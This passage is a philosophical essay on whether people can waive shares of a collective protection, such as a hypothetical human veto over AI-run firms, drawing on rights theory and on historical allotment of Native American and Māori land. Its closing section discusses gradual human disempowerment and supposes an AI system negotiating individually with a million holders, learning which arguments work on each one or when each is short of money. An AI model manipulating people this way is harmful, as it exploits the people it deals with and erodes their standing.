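When people sell one after another and someone can see which sale was last, one could fairly reply that the last sale was never permissible, so a permissible set has not turned into an impermissible one. That reply doesn't fit secret, simultaneous bids. If 700,000 holders sign in the same week, none of their waivers is pivotal. Steiner's compossible rights don't restore the premise either. People who stay within such rights violate no one else's, but it remains open whether anybody has a right against the combination.

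The proviso itself is a poor fit for the veto in other ways:

- *The baseline is low.* Nozick compares people's position with what it would have been had nobody appropriated anything, and expects violations only in catastrophes or on desert islands. A loss of $10,000 each might not count. By a similar comparison, the holders are no worse off than if no legislature had ever created the veto.
- *Losses from competition don't count.* If someone appropriates materials and starts competing with an existing seller, the seller has no complaint under the proviso. The worker who keeps her right to paid rest while her neighbour waives his would have none either.
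- *Compensation cures the violation.* If the firm had to compensate only the people who kept their shares, it would owe them $4 billion of the $10 billion loss and could then go ahead.

It would take a separate argument to show that holders are entitled to the veto's protection. Nozick's logical point about combinations carries over, and so does his view of where the restriction falls. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes, even if he came by it innocently and the other water holes dried up. The limit on what he may do grows as the alternatives disappear. Nozick treats this limit as part of the property right from the start, so applying it doesn't override anyone's right. A power to waive could come with a similar condition.

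### Free one at a time

Cohen's best-known example, from *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), puts ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone may use the key to leave, but the door will let only one person out, and nobody tries. Each of the ten is free to go, since no one would stop him, but only because the others aren't using their own freedom to leave. As a group they are not free to leave. Cohen was responding to the claim that capitalism forces no worker to stay a worker, because any of them could save up and start a small business. Perhaps any of them could, but there is room for only a few to do so.

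Veto holders have a freedom of the same kind. Any group of up to 599,999 of them can take the firm's money and still be protected by the veto, but all million can't. If someone waives early and stays protected, it is because at least 400,001 others did not waive.

This shows that holders depend on one another, but not that they owe one another anything. A prisoner who picks up Cohen's key doesn't obviously wrong the other nine. To get from dependence to a claim, we need an argument about fairness.

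H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their own liberty under shared rules, they have a right that those who benefit from their restraint do the same. Suppose 900,000 veto holders have publicly turned down $100 each so that the veto will survive. A neighbour who counts on this and takes the $100 gets both the money and the protection that the others gave up $100 each to keep. By this principle, they can reasonably say that she has treated them unfairly.

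Nozick thought this principle far too strong. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed listening from your window for months when your own day arrives. Nozick denies that you have to give up the day, since you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer neither the entertainment nor the duty. George Klosko's *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) answers that some benefits, such as national defence, are so important that people can owe a share of the burden without having agreed to accept them, as long as the benefit is worth the burden and the burden is fairly divided.

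A veto over the rules that protect humans from AI-run firms is more like defence than entertainment. But Hart's principle also requires that people are restraining themselves, and in the original case very few may be. The holders opened their letters separately and made no pledge. Some who kept their shares probably never read the offer, or were holding out for more. As far as the bus driver could tell, she wasn't exploiting anybody's sacrifice.

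If the holders had pledged to refuse, she would be like Hohfeld's landowner who promised not to sell to Z. Her waiver would take effect, but it would wrong the people who relied on her. Only those who kept the pledge would have that claim, and their claim would weaken as others broke the pledge, because nobody has to keep making sacrifices for a protection that is already lost.

### What a limit costs the people it stops

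Even a fair limit takes more from some people than from others. Suppose the firm offers $2,000 a share. That money may keep a holder who is behind on her rent in her home, while a rich holder would hardly notice it. A limit preserves $10,000 worth of protection for both but takes away an offer that only one of them needed. Wackenheim, who lost his job while the officials who defended his dignity kept theirs, made a similar complaint.

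The objection is a good one against a limit that offers nothing in return, but weaker against a limit that compensates the people who need the money. If 50,000 holders badly need the $2,000, replacing it would cost $100 million, or $100 for each of the million holders, each of whom keeps $10,000. People who benefit from the limit can hardly call this too expensive, and if they refuse to pay, Klosko's condition that burdens be fairly divided isn't met. The poorest holders may also have the most to lose when the rules change. That gives them a reason to want the limit, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to ignore their need to pay rent.

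A limit on numbers also treats late waivers differently from early ones. With a limit of 500,000, the 500,000th person to sign gets her money, and the next, with the same letter and the same debts, gets nothing. Their waivers may differ in their effect on the veto, but neither of them did anything to deserve her place in the queue. A complete ban would treat them alike by refusing both, but it would also block half a million harmless waivers. A fair way of sharing out the places seems better. Early signers are likely to be the people the firm wrote to first, and the firm has its own reasons for choosing them.

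The most serious reply is that limiting what people may give up uses them for the benefit of others. The Fraser Institute explains in *Theory of Rights* (2022) that, in Nozick's theory, rights are "moral side constraints" on what anyone may do, and benefits to other people don't justify breaching them. A law that makes the bus driver keep a share she would rather sell seems to use her to preserve everyone else's position.

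How bad this is depends on the entitlement. The bus driver can't give up a veto that a legislature gave her to protect a million people, but she doesn't have to work, vote or even think about the veto again. A shareholder who can't sell without the company's consent is in much the same position, and few would say that the company is using her as a means. Wackenheim's case is harder, because the state restricted how he could use his own body to earn a living. Workers who want to give up a limit on their hours fall somewhere in between. The more an entitlement concerns the holder's own life, the weaker the case for making her keep it for other people's sake.

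### Whether the holders who kept their shares were wronged

On balance, people still have the power to waive the veto, although probably not their rights against slavery or racial discrimination. Even if each waiver is permissible, the whole set may not be. A person who has made no pledge and knows of no common restraint does not owe it to others to keep her rights, so the 400,000 probably have no complaint against the bus driver.

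Those who refused have a better claim against the firm. Each holder dealt with one share, but the firm planned the whole set of waivers and knew how it would affect people who had refused. If the firm made its offers secretly to exploit each holder's ignorance of the others, it did what Nozick's water buyer did. The firm might answer that each share was only a share in a veto that lapses at 600,000 waivers, so those who kept theirs have lost nothing they were entitled to. That may be correct under the rules as they stood. If so, the complaint is against the legislature, which could have attached a limit to the shares before anyone received a letter. No holder had an unlimited power to waive at that point, so a limit would not have taken one away.

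## Rights that belong to a group and who may give them up

The complaint against the legislature in the veto example was that it set no limit on how many shares people could waive. A more basic complaint would be that it should never have split the veto into a million shares. Perhaps the protection belonged to the holders together from the start, so no individual had a share to waive.

A *group right* is a right that a set of people hold jointly rather than individually. A common example is a nation's right to govern itself, which is more than the sum of its citizens' rights to run their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* makes clear that most rights that come with belonging to a group are held by individual members. A student may use the university library because she is a member of the university, but a librarian who turns her away wrongs her, not the university.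 An indigenous people's special right to fish in certain waters could be a group right, or it could be an individual right if each member holds and exercises it for himself.

### Two ways for a group to hold a right

Joseph Raz, an interest theorist, gave the most influential account of jointly held rights in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, a group of people have a *collective right* if three conditions hold:

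- Some interest of human beings justifies placing somebody else under a duty.
- It is an interest that people have, as members of the group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
- No single member's interest in the good would be enough by itself to justify the duty.

A public good, in this sense, is available to every member of the group if it is available to any, and one member's use does not leave less for the others.

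The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates group rights with a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety would not oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all the pedestrians might. If the authorities paid one pedestrian $50 to release them from this duty, they would still have to build the walkways, because they owe the walkways to the pedestrians as a group. At most, she would have given up her own right to complain.

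If the veto is like the walkways, the bus driver's signature has much less effect than the firm hoped. The duty to seek the holders' consent rests on the interests of a million people, and her letter removes at most one person's interests from the total. Letters from 600,000 people remove much more, and Raz accepts that numbers affect both whether a group has a right and how weighty it is. But the interests of the remaining 400,000 might still justify the duty. If so, a rule that ends the veto at 600,000 waivers takes a right away from people who never waived it.

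The philosopher Peter Jones contrasts this *collective* conception, in which the members hold the right jointly, with an older, *corporate* one, in which the group itself holds the right much as a person would. A football club fits the corporate conception well. It remains the same club after every player has left, and its interests can conflict with a player's, for instance when it would win more matches without him. If a group holds a right in this way, members who sign separately cannot release it, just as a club's supporters cannot sell its ground. If the members hold the right jointly, they could presumably release it together, but somebody has to decide what counts as a joint release.

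### How much of human standing passes Raz's test

Human standing easily meets Raz's first condition. People have a strong interest in not having AI-run firms rewrite the rules against them, and that seems enough reason to place duties on the firms and the rule-makers. Whether human standing meets the other two conditions depends on which part of it is at issue.

| Part of human standing | Is it a public good among humans? | Is one person's interest too little to justify the duty? |
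|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | No | No |
| Ownership of particular things | No | No |
| A shared veto | Yes | Yes |
| A duty to consult humans as a body | Yes | Probably |

While the veto lasts, it protects both the people who waived their shares and those who kept them. One person's $10,000 would hardly oblige a legislature to get the consent of a million people before changing a rule. Legal personhood differs in both respects. A court can hear one person and turn away the next, and one person's interest in being heard is enough to oblige the court to hear them.

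On this test, the parts of standing that many people would most want to keep are individual rights. This may matter less than it seems, because one person who gave up her legal personhood would not directly remove anyone else's. Individual rights can also depend on a public good. A person may own her house alone, but she shares the general security of human property with every other human owner, and they might have a collective right to that security.

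Denise Réaume thinks the goods that only groups can have a right to are *participatory goods*, which a person can enjoy only if other people enjoy them too. Jeremy Waldron calls them communal goods. Both writers' examples include friendship, team games and convivial parties. Réaume thinks that being a public good isn't enough to make something the object of a group right. Clean air is a public good, yet each person in a town can have her own right to breathe it.

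By this standard, the veto looks more like clean air. Each holder gets protection worth $10,000 and would value it just as much if her neighbour had no use for it. Governing oneself along with others, however, may be participatory. If nearly everyone sold their votes, the few remaining voters would each have more influence than before, but they would no longer be taking part in a people's self-government.

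James Morauta replies to Réaume that one person could logically have a right that others join him in a shared activity. The objection to such a right is moral, because if one citizen alone had a right that his nation govern itself, he would have a claim over his fellow citizens' lives that they lacked. Self-government is a group right largely because people assume that nobody has such a privilege.

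On Réaume's account, a linguistic minority may have a right that the majority not prevent it from using its language, and perhaps a right to the majority's help, but it has no right to force its own reluctant members to speak the language. Likewise, even if human self-government is a participatory good, people don't owe it to one another to take part.

### Whether humanity can hold a right or give one up

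Unlike a company with a million shareholders, humanity has no register of members and no address, and some theorists would conclude that it can't hold rights at all. Adina Preda, a will theorist, allows group rights only to organised groups with a procedure for making decisions, because only they can act intentionally as groups. Peter French draws a similar line between a business corporation, which can form and revise its plans, and the people waiting at a bus stop. On his criteria, humanity is more like the people at the bus stop. Even the United Nations General Assembly counts the votes of states, not of people.

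This test gives a strange result in the veto case. The firm that collects the waivers has policies and decision procedures, so it qualifies easily. Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as a person if it can take on obligations and honour them, and an AI-run firm could probably do that too. Humanity would fail both tests. The buyer could then hold rights as a group while the people it was buying from could not, although they had far more to lose. Being well organised is a good reason to trust a group to exercise a right, but it doesn't seem to be a good reason to limit group rights to organised groups.

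Interest theorists avoid this result. An infant can have a right to care without being able to demand or waive it, and on the collective conception a set of people needs only a strong enough shared interest to hold a right. Humanity could therefore hold a right that nobody can currently give up, because there is no agent to do so. If humans agreed on a way to decide, they could give it up, so the right isn't inalienable.

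Each holder answered a question about her own share, so the firm can't add up those answers to find out how the holders would vote on the whole veto. If the firm argues that 600,000 signatures out of a million already amount to a decision, by a bigger majority than most referendums require, it is treating those answers as votes on the whole veto.

A right that nobody can waive also has a cost. If the firm offered every holder $30,000, it would be paying $30 billion for something worth $10 billion to them, and most would be glad to accept. Without an agent to accept on their behalf, they would lose $20 billion. With one, a buyer would have a single party to persuade, mislead or bribe. (The forms that joint consent could take need separate treatment.)

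### People who are not yet born

Even a unanimous decision by the living would leave some people out. Suppose all million holders vote to sell the veto for $12,000 each, and each gains $2,000 overall. The veto would also have protected their children. If another million people grow up under the new rules and lose $10,000 each, the total loss is $20 billion, while the firm has paid only $12 billion. The second million received none of that money, and nobody could have asked for their consent.

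The two conceptions of group rights have different consequences for people born later. Dwight Newman has pointed out that on the collective conception, a change in a group's membership changes who holds the right. This helps people born later, because they have the same interest their parents had, and that interest can justify the same duty, whatever their parents signed. On the corporate conception, the group is a single lasting entity, so it might give up the right permanently, as a nation cedes territory by treaty. Later members would then join a group that no longer had the right, and they would need some further protection, such as a rule that whoever acts for the group must act for its future members too.

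Parfit raised a difficulty for any complaint that future people might make. In *Reasons and Persons* he observes that large changes in policy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. Someone who would never have been born if the veto had survived can't easily claim that its ending made her worse off.

The *non-identity problem* is serious for a complaint that compares two lives the same person might have led, but it has less force against a complaint about rights. A child born into slavery lacks something that others owe her, even if her parents would never have met had they been free. Feinberg argues in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that later people will certainly have interests, though we don't yet know who they will be, and that this is enough to give them claims on us now.

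A ban on waivers binds later generations too, but they could repeal it. If the veto had been permanently sold, they would have to persuade the firms to give it back. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not burden it with obligations for the next. This principle therefore counts more strongly against a permanent sale of the veto than against a permanent ban on selling it.

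### Whether group rights reduce to individual ones

Some philosophers reject group rights. Jan Narveson objects that only individuals can literally make decisions or hold values, and Michael Hartney argues that only the lives of individual people have ultimate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most such criticism applies to the corporate conception. The collective conception bases a group's rights on the interests of its members and does not treat the group as having value of its own.

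Even if every group right is just a bundle of individual rights, as a critic could argue, the firm still has obligations to the people who refused. Suppose a factory pays 600 of a town's 1,000 residents for permission to pollute. If each resident has her own right to clean air, the factory still owes clean air to the other 400, and it can't pollute only the air that the 600 breathe. Similarly, if each of the million people has an individual claim to the veto's protection, the bus driver can release only hers. The firm can't change the rules for everybody and still meet the claims of the 400,000 who refused.

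The holders who refused can therefore have a complaint without a group right, but they need a claim to the protection itself as well as a share in controlling it.

### Which side a ban on waiving falls on

The other common objection is that groups with rights will use them against their own members. Will Kymlicka answers it by distinguishing two kinds of group rights. He defends *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of outsiders, but is reluctant to allow *internal restrictions*, which limit the liberty of the group's own members.

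*Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) uses the example of settlement to show that individual rights don't make external protections unnecessary. A government can encourage its citizens to move to a minority's homeland until the minority is outnumbered there. John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, expected the Métis to be "swamped by the influx of settlers". No member of the minority has to lose a vote or the freedom to speak, and each settler only exercises a right to move within his own country. The minority's collective loss results from many individual moves rather than from waivers. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement by citing this right to move.

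Minorities have responded by demanding that certain land be reserved for them, or that newcomers live in the area for a long time before voting there. When critics call such demands illiberal, Kymlicka replies that Western majorities restrict immigration for the same reason.

A ban on waiving is hard to classify because it is meant to keep outsiders from gaining control, but it restricts the group's own members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka discusses a close parallel, land that an indigenous community owns in common. Members find it harder to borrow because they have less property to use as collateral. He accepts that this significantly restricts their liberty, but treats it as a by-product of an external protection.

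How one classifies a ban on waiving a right affects which kind of group right could justify the ban. According to *Group rights and shared interests*, people who hold a right jointly can't hold it against themselves, so the collective conception does not allow for internal restrictions. Only a group that is separate from its members could have rights over them. If a ban on waiving required a group to have rights over its members, the collective conception, which is the more plausible of the two, could not support it.

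Protecting a jointly held right from individual waivers probably doesn't require an internal restriction, meaning a restriction on the group's own members. In Hohfeld's terms, a rule that makes a bus driver's waiver ineffective denies her a power but places no duty on her. She may still sign the waiver, but it will have no effect, just as one of two joint owners can't sell the whole house alone. A law that fined her for signing, or made her use her vote, would be an internal restriction. Voiding her waiver is an external protection, provided that the right really was joint. If the right was hers alone, the ban takes something from her, and the argument from autonomy applies.

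Someone also has to decide whether the ban continues. Critics of group rights worry that a group's established members will decide this to suit themselves, often at the expense of women or dissenters. With the veto, rich holders might keep a ban that poorer ones would gladly lift. The poorer holders couldn't escape it by leaving the group, as members of a club can, because the group is all of humanity.

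Outsiders also have reason to worry. If numbers add weight to a right, as Raz believes, the small interests of several billion people could outweigh a serious interest of a much smaller group. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, they would be outsiders too.

### The division of tribal land in the United States

Governments have sometimes deliberately broken up a group's holdings. In the *Act of February 8, 1887*, known as the General Allotment Act or the Dawes Act, the U.S. Congress set out to divide tribal reservations into individual holdings. The head of a household could receive 160 acres. The government would hold each allotment in trust for 25 years and then transfer it outright to the owner, who could sell it to anyone. According to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*, the aim was to dissolve tribal lands and tribal leadership and to assimilate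 Native American families. The tribes resisted, but according to *Dawes General Allotment Act*, 118 of the 213 reservations were divided under government pressure.

Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. (*Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million for 1934.) Most of this land was lost because the government declared whatever remained of a reservation after each household had its allotment "surplus" and disposed of it, rather than through many small sales. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* puts the surplus at about 60 million acres.

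| | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Land held in 1887 | 138 |
| Lost as "surplus" | about 60 |
| Lost in all other ways | about 26 to 30 |
| Land held in 1934 | 48 to 52 |

Sales by individual owners therefore account for at most a third of the loss. The surplus often included the most productive land. The government paid the tribes for some of it and simply opened the rest to settlers, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. An 1867 treaty had required three-quarters of the adult men of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache to agree before the tribes gave up any of their shared reservation, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could dispose of the land without their agreement.

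The remaining third includes much that was not freely sold. FEMA reports that some owners lost their property to swindlers. An owner who received full title also became liable for property tax, and if he couldn't pay, he could lose the land without having waived any right to it. From 1906, a law that Project 1492 calls the Forced Fee Patenting Act let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner competent and give him full title early, even if he hadn't asked for it.

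Allotment is therefore weak evidence that valid waivers alone can destroy a group's position. It is better evidence that much depends on what happens before anyone makes an offer, since members of a tribe could not sell off its land piece by piece until Congress gave each of them a piece to sell. Children born after a tribe had distributed its land usually got no allotment, though they would have shared in land that the tribe still held.

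Even voluntary land sales could harm other members of the community. Legal History Blog (2016) summarises a paper by Malcolm Lavoie, who argues that selling parts of a community's land may weaken the group's ability to preserve its culture and way of life. *Wrongs of Property Rights* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a reserve that produces food and a cultural good. Under common ownership, people are tempted to leave the work to others. Private plots remove that temptation, but they can also erode the culture and leave the community worse off. This illustrates the theory of the second best, which holds that when an economy has several flaws, correcting one may make things worse overall. The model shows that private plots can have this effect, but not that they did on any particular reservation.

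### Individual title in New Zealand

New Zealand's Native Lands Acts began with a waiver by the Crown. Under the Treaty of Waitangi, only the Crown could buy land from Māori, a right known as *pre-emption*. In the preamble to the 1862 Act, the Crown offered to "waive" this right "in favour of the Natives". Boast explains in *Te tango whenua* that pre-emption had been partly a protection against private buyers, though it also let the government buy cheaply. Te Ara's *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865* quotes the justice minister, Henry Sewell, as saying more bluntly that the aims were to bring most of the North Island's land "within the reach of colonisation" and to bring about "the detribalisation of the Māori".

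The Acts set up the Native Land Court to convert customary title, in which many people had overlapping rights, into freehold. From 1865 a title could list no more than ten owners. Lawmakers may have meant those listed to be trustees for everyone else, but those listed became the legal owners and could sell the land. A tribe could in theory hold title to a large block, but Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865* reports that this apparently never happened.

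A new Act in 1873 required the court to record every owner, which gave buyers another method. Government officers bought as many individual shares in a block as they could, and the court then divided the block. If a hundred people owned 1,000 acres equally and forty of them sold, the government took 400 acres, the other sixty kept 600, and the officers could start again on those. Boast says that the process often continued until the original owners had virtually nothing left. The method required no minimum number of sellers, and although each seller gave up only her own share, each division left less shared land.

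Between 1870 and 1928 the Crown acquired about 4 million hectares in the North Island and private buyers acquired perhaps another 1.5 to 2 million, together roughly half the island's area. According to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, based on an official map, Māori land in the North Island covered between 9 and 10 million acres in 1895 and 7.4 million in 1910. By 1920 Māori owned about 8% of New Zealand, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*.

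Two other kinds of loss should be counted separately. After the wars of the 1860s, the government confiscated land in Waikato, Taranaki and elsewhere, some of it from tribes that had fought on the government's side. Before the court opened, the Crown had already bought about two-thirds of the country, mostly through deeds that chiefs signed for whole areas. By 1865, sales to the Crown and the New Zealand Company had left Māori with little more than 1% of the South Island, according to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*.

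The early purchases suggest that group ownership alone does not protect a right. Māori lost this land, which had not been divided into individual shares, faster than the land that the court later divided. When only a group can give up a right, its safety depends on the decisions of those who sign for the group. These signatories could lawfully sell only to the Crown, whose agent told them that British settlement would make them richer. Boast doubts that sellers in some regions understood what a sale meant, and the reserves the Crown promised were often too small to live on.

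The later sales were also of mixed quality. Many Māori sold willingly, and in 1873 a commission of inquiry into land in Hawke's Bay rejected claims that settlers had bought by fraud. But it strongly criticised the court. A survey alone could cost 20 to 25% of a block's value, and owners had to travel to distant towns and pay for food and lodging during the hearings. Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne region, testified that people who came to hearings at Cambridge had run up bills for provisions equal to the value of their land. Some chiefs also sold to pay off debts that traders had encouraged. Someone who sells her land to pay for proving that it's hers has consented to the sale, but under pressure that the court created.

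Parliament tried to slow the losses in 1909 by requiring owners to decide on sales at public meetings, but in 1913 the government, the largest buyer, exempted itself from this requirement.

### The 1934 limits on sale and their cost

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and extended the trust on existing allotments indefinitely. It let the Secretary of the Interior return unsold surplus land to the tribes. At first, the owner of an allotment in trust could sell it only to the tribe, and only with the Secretary's approval, but the owner could also leave it to heirs or exchange it for land of equal value. The Act did not undo earlier sales. Each tribe could vote to reject it, as the Navajo narrowly did.

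Other countries have a similar rule for land that indigenous peoples hold under their own customs. In *The Inalienability of Aboriginal Title*, McNeil (2002) calls the rule that such title can pass only to the Crown a central principle of the common law, and cites leading decisions in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Lavoie finds that the rule's historical justifications ranged from military strategy to racial paternalism, and that none is adequate today. He instead defends limits on sale as a way to protect a group's collective autonomy.

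The American limits kept land in Native hands but made life harder for the owners. A bank won't normally lend against land it could never sell, so an owner who wanted to buy a tractor or drill a well found it harder to borrow. If he wanted to leave, his only potential buyer might have little money. He also needed an official's permission for decisions that his white neighbours made for themselves. Allotment owners bore these burdens, while the whole tribe shared the benefit.

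They are difficult to total. One could compare what trust land produces with what nearby freehold land does, but buyers had taken much of the best land before 1934, so some of the difference would reflect poorer soil rather than the limits on sale.

The most visible harm built up over decades. When an owner died, the heirs inherited shares in the whole allotment, which their own heirs divided again. This had started under the 1887 Act, but the indefinite trust allowed it to continue because the heirs could not easily sell the land and split the money. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. It brought in $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

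Congress tried to solve this in 1983 by transferring the smallest shares to the tribe, without compensation, when their owners died. The Court struck the measure down because even a tiny share was property that its owner was entitled to pass on. New Zealand went further with a similar problem. From 1953, according to Boast, Māori whose share in a piece of land was worth less than £25 had to sell it to an official trustee. The policy was unpopular because for many of them a share was a place to stand, whatever its price. Parliament abolished it in 1974.

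## What changes when AI systems receive the waivers

The officers who bought up Māori land one share at a time had to find each owner and agree a price. An AI system could make offers to a million people in an afternoon. It might also make them when people have much less to bargain with than they do now.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose influence over their civilisation even if no AI system seizes power. They give two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which they risk losing if they neglect people. A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to fund schools,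 and one that needs soldiers must avoid making enemies of their families.

AI could end this dependence through many separate decisions. A firm replaces its accountants with a cheaper AI system, a ministry has another system draft its regulations, and an army replaces sentries with drones. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, and a firm that kept its accountants might lose business to its rivals. But once most employers and agencies have done the same, few people can live on wages, and the state gets its revenue from AI-run firms. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries funded by oil, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them.

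They also doubt that one institution could protect people if another failed. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

This is an argument from incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far the process has gone. They suggest measures such as the share of economic output that comes from AI, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The comparison with oil gives the thesis some support, but not much. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens' wages and needs their work. No state has ever stopped needing its people entirely, so there is no precedent for what such a state would do.

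Few of the handovers to AI systems are waivers. An accountant who loses her job to software loses leverage, as do people who can no longer strike effectively, but she hasn't released anyone from a duty. Human standing is supposed to remain after people lose leverage, so it matters a great deal whether they would keep it.

### Whether rights could replace leverage

The main objection to the thesis is that people would keep their legal rights even if nobody needed their labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this argument in defending its proposal for "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems could hold assets and bear liability. It accepts that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but argues that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, especially to people who had lost their jobs, and that humans could still elect representatives and regulate AI.

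Kulveit and colleagues allow for part of this. In their milder scenario, people stay rich by today's standards, through redistribution or the capital they own, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. They argue that elections could continue but matter less if politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates an irreversible loss of human capacity. In the simulation, ordinary safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this loss from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on how Sahoo built the simulation, so they are weak evidence of how long real institutions would last.

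Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that people keep their rights. If people can sell their rights one by one, the objection is still fairly strong for private property, but it is weak for shared protections that people can give up individually. Someone who sells a house usually gets roughly what it was worth to her, so she has less property but more money. Someone who sells a share in the veto may accept a few dollars, because her share is very unlikely to decide the outcome. The objection is also fairly strong for rights that nobody can sell, and bans on selling votes make voting safer in this respect.

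Losing leverage also makes people more willing to sell. An offer of $2,000 is 5% of a year's income for someone who earns $40,000. If wages collapse and she lives on $8,000, the same offer is worth a quarter of her income. She may understand the offer as well as before and be as free to decline it, but more people in her position will accept. Redistribution would then help protect rights as well as incomes, because people with enough to live on can more easily turn an offer down. But a state that funded redistribution by taxing AI-run firms would have its own reasons not to obstruct them.

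*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) judges such changes by whether people can reverse them. It doesn't count delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this test, delegating the bus driver's share is very different from waiving it. She can let an AI system vote the share for her and take it back next year, but if she and 599,999 others waive their shares irrevocably, they give up one of the ways people could have reversed other changes.

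### What researchers have measured

The best available data concern how people rely on AI in conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really her own, or with actions that didn't fit her values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also checked for signs of harm that had already happened, such as a user regretting that she had sent a message Claude wrote.

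| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

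Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. Among conversations that users chose to rate, cases with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kind of person who sends ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential for harm a thumbs-up more often than average.

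The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets something rarely comes back to tell the chatbot. The severity ratings are also fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but one level is quite a large difference on a four-level scale.

The study doesn't measure waivers. It observes people relying on an AI system in conversation, and someone who lets Claude write a message to her ex-husband has not given up any entitlement. Sharma and colleagues also make clear that deferring to an AI system isn't harmful in itself. Their results matter here mainly because they show that some people ask one model what to do and then do it. If 700,000 veto holders asked the same assistant whether to sign, it could correctly tell each of them that her share would almost certainly make no difference, and the holders would lose $10 billion by following advice that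 was good for each of them individually.

Expert opinion is the other main source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the specialists could see the group's answers and revise their own. They assessed 24 risks over a five-year horizon, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems.

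The panel considered concentration of power one of the five most severe risks, but not loss of agency. It estimated an 18% chance that concentration of power would lead to catastrophe under current practices. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. But the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

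These numbers are probably a better guide to what specialists worry about than to what will happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel had no record of accurate forecasting and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. They also suggest that their severity scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. If so, loss of agency may have ranked lower partly because it is hard to picture as an event before 2030.

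The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but thought governments and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for preventing them.

### What an AI system adds to the buyer's methods

A buyer could divide and conquer long before AI, and a letter is enough to make an offer that pays only pivotal holders. AI would make it much cheaper to treat each holder differently. Suppose the lowest prices at which the million holders would sign are spread evenly between $0 and $10.

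| Method | Payments for 600,000 waivers | Cost of a million conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same $6 offer to everyone | $3.6 million | none | $3.6 million |
| A human negotiator, at $20 a conversation | $1.8 million | $20 million | $21.8 million |
| An AI system, at 10 cents a conversation | $1.8 million | $0.1 million | $1.9 million |

A buyer who knows each person's lowest price can pay the same 600,000 people $3 each on average. Hiring human negotiators to find those prices costs far more than it saves, so the buyer makes everyone the same offer. A buyer with an AI system can afford to negotiate with each person. In the Copenhagen experiment on exclusive contracts, letting sellers make different offers to different buyers had no significant effect on its own, but the buyers in that experiment all faced the same payoffs, so the sellers had no differences to exploit.

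Each holder still gets a price she is willing to accept, and her waiver may be valid. The same conversation could reveal which argument works on her or when she is short of money, and a system that used this against her might be manipulating her. The example doesn't depend on manipulation, because the saving comes entirely from knowing which holders to pay less.

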